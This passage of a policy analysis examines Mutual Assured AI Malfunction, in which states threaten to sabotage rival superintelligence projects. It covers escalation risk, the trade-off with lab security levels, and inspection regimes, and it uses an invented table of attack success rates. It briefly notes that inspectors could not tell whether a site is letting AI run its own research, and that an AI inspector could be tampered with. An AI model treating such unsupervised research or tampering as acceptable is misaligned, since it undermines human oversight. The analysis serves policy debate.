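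Sabotage may also work only a few times. The victim learns something about its defences from each covert attack it discovers, so Barnett and Scher ask whether the available methods might run out. Proponents of MAIM can reply that the threat only needs to last for some years, but nobody knows whether it would last long enough.

### Early strikes and nuclear escalation

A state that expects its rival to hide, disperse or protect its computing has a reason to attack soon. In the model of physical strikes, attacks on chip production also cause longer delays when they come early, which is another reason not to wait. But governments would have the least evidence early on that the project was dangerous. Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too soon.

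Hendrycks and Khoja accept that danger but attribute it to the race itself. They say that if states are rational and don't cooperate, conflict over superintelligence is unavoidable, and clear warnings are safer than improvised attacks. This is a fair answer to critics who blame MAIM for creating the problem, but it doesn't show that MAIM reduces it, because announcing a readiness to sabotage data centres also gives rivals a reason to hide them.

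The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think those words better describe a bid for total dominance, and expect other governments to accept sabotage as self-defence once they understand the stakes. Current law doesn't support their position, because building a powerful model is not an armed attack and fear of what its owner might do later does not normally justify force.

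The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes that its rival is training its most advanced model there. The country under attack might not be able to tell whether the missiles carried nuclear warheads. Supporters of MAIM reply that states would start with milder measures, which would leave time to negotiate. That may be true in a slow crisis, but a government that thought superintelligence was only weeks away might skip the milder measures.

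Past cases offer limited reassurance. Barnett and Scher mention sabotage of the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea, but none of these cases shows how the United States or China would respond. Germany was already at war with its saboteurs, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and North Korea built them despite the sabotage. Russia and Ukraine kept attacking each other's data centres in 2026, but that isn't a close parallel either, because they were already at war.

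The risk of war remains even if states reject Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Barnett and Scher rate that risk as high both under mutual threats of sabotage and if the United States races for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they can't determine whether MAIM or a race for dominance is more likely to lead to nuclear escalation, and they prefer international cooperation to both.

RAND researchers have proposed other ways to reduce the fear of losing the race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends restraint, mutual assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without aiming to win the race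 or slow it down. A state that expected to survive losing the race would have less reason to attack the leader, but the same resilience would make MAIM's threats less effective.

### Why better security could undermine MAIM

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack. MAIM applies similar reasoning to data centres. If a leading state could make its AI projects immune to sabotage, the threat would no longer restrain it.

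Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race and others for people with the opposite preference, but doesn't choose between them. The first list goes further than Hendrycks and Khoja do, and includes not pursuing SL5, the top security level, so that rivals can see more and cyberattacks remain effective. The second includes strengthening data centres and learning to train models across several sites.

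Better security could also change which attacks a rival considers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if frontier developers became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles might be the only threat left. Attacks would probably be rarer but far more dangerous.

Weak security carries its own risks. A spy who can see a training run may also be able to copy the model or damage it, and may not work for the country that MAIM's supporters had in mind. Each theft would put a dangerous model in more hands, though theft might also reduce the pressure for sabotage, since a rival that can copy each new model has less reason to fear falling far behind. An American president would find it hard to tell OpenAI or Anthropic to leave its networks open to Chinese intelligence, and the companies' customers would object too.

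For now, developers can improve basic security without weakening MAIM much. SL3 is meant to withstand criminal groups and many insiders, but the most capable intelligence agencies would still have ways to carry out sabotage. Stronger security begins to conflict seriously with MAIM at SL4 and SL5, where the defences are meant to stop states.

### Whether a site can stop thieves but not states

Barnett and Scher write that mutual sabotage requires security strong enough to keep models away from non-state groups but weak enough for states to observe and disrupt each other's projects. The table tests this with invented numbers, on the assumption that 20 criminal groups each try once, a rival state can try twice, and all attempts are independent.

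| Security | Success of one criminal group | At least one of 20 succeeds | Success of one state attempt | At least one of two succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Intermediate | 3% | 46% | 60% | 84% |
| High | 0.5% | 10% | 10% | 19% |

In the earlier example, sabotage needed more than an 80% chance of success to deter a project worth 100. Intermediate security leaves the rival state's chance just above 80%, but gives criminals a 46% chance of getting in. High security cuts the criminals' chance to 10%, but makes the state's chance too low to deter the project. With other numbers, a middle level of security could be workable, but only if states were much more capable than every criminal group and remained so.

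That gap is unlikely to be stable. Criminals can buy better tools, and states can hire criminals or recruit insiders. A developer also can't leave a weakness that only China's intelligence service can use. Even if security engineers found the right level of security, they would have to keep adjusting it as attackers improved, without knowing exactly how capable they were.

### Inspections as an alternative to weak security

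A government could let a rival's inspectors into a training site that was closed to everyone else, so the rival could see what was happening there without breaking in. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent, because American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' design.

Inspectors could count AI chips and measure a site's electricity use without seeing any model weights. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention verifying chip locations and using AI to assist inspections. But inspectors couldn't tell from chip counts and power readings whether a site was serving customers or letting AI run its own research. To find out, they would need access to logs or code, which would also be valuable to a thief.

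An AI inspector might reduce this problem by examining the records privately and reporting only whether the developer had broken the rules. Both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector, and would need a way to settle disputes about its findings. A limit on the number of chips in one place would be easier to check than a ban on a type of research, but would do less to stop progress through better algorithms.

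Inspection also can't stop a forbidden project once somebody finds it. If a site were open to inspectors but secure against hackers and insiders, a rival that discovered a violation might be able to respond only with sanctions or missiles. The two governments could agree beforehand on less dangerous remedies, such as shutting down some of the chips under joint supervision. Barnett and Scher favour an international "off switch" of this kind, with the technical and legal capacity to halt dangerous AI development everywhere.

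Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will lead to such agreements, because fear of sabotage would give rivals a reason to accept inspections. A state that strengthened security at its sites before inspections began might appear to be preparing for a race, and its rival might attack before the work was finished. If inspections came first, both states could protect their models from theft with less risk of alarming each other.
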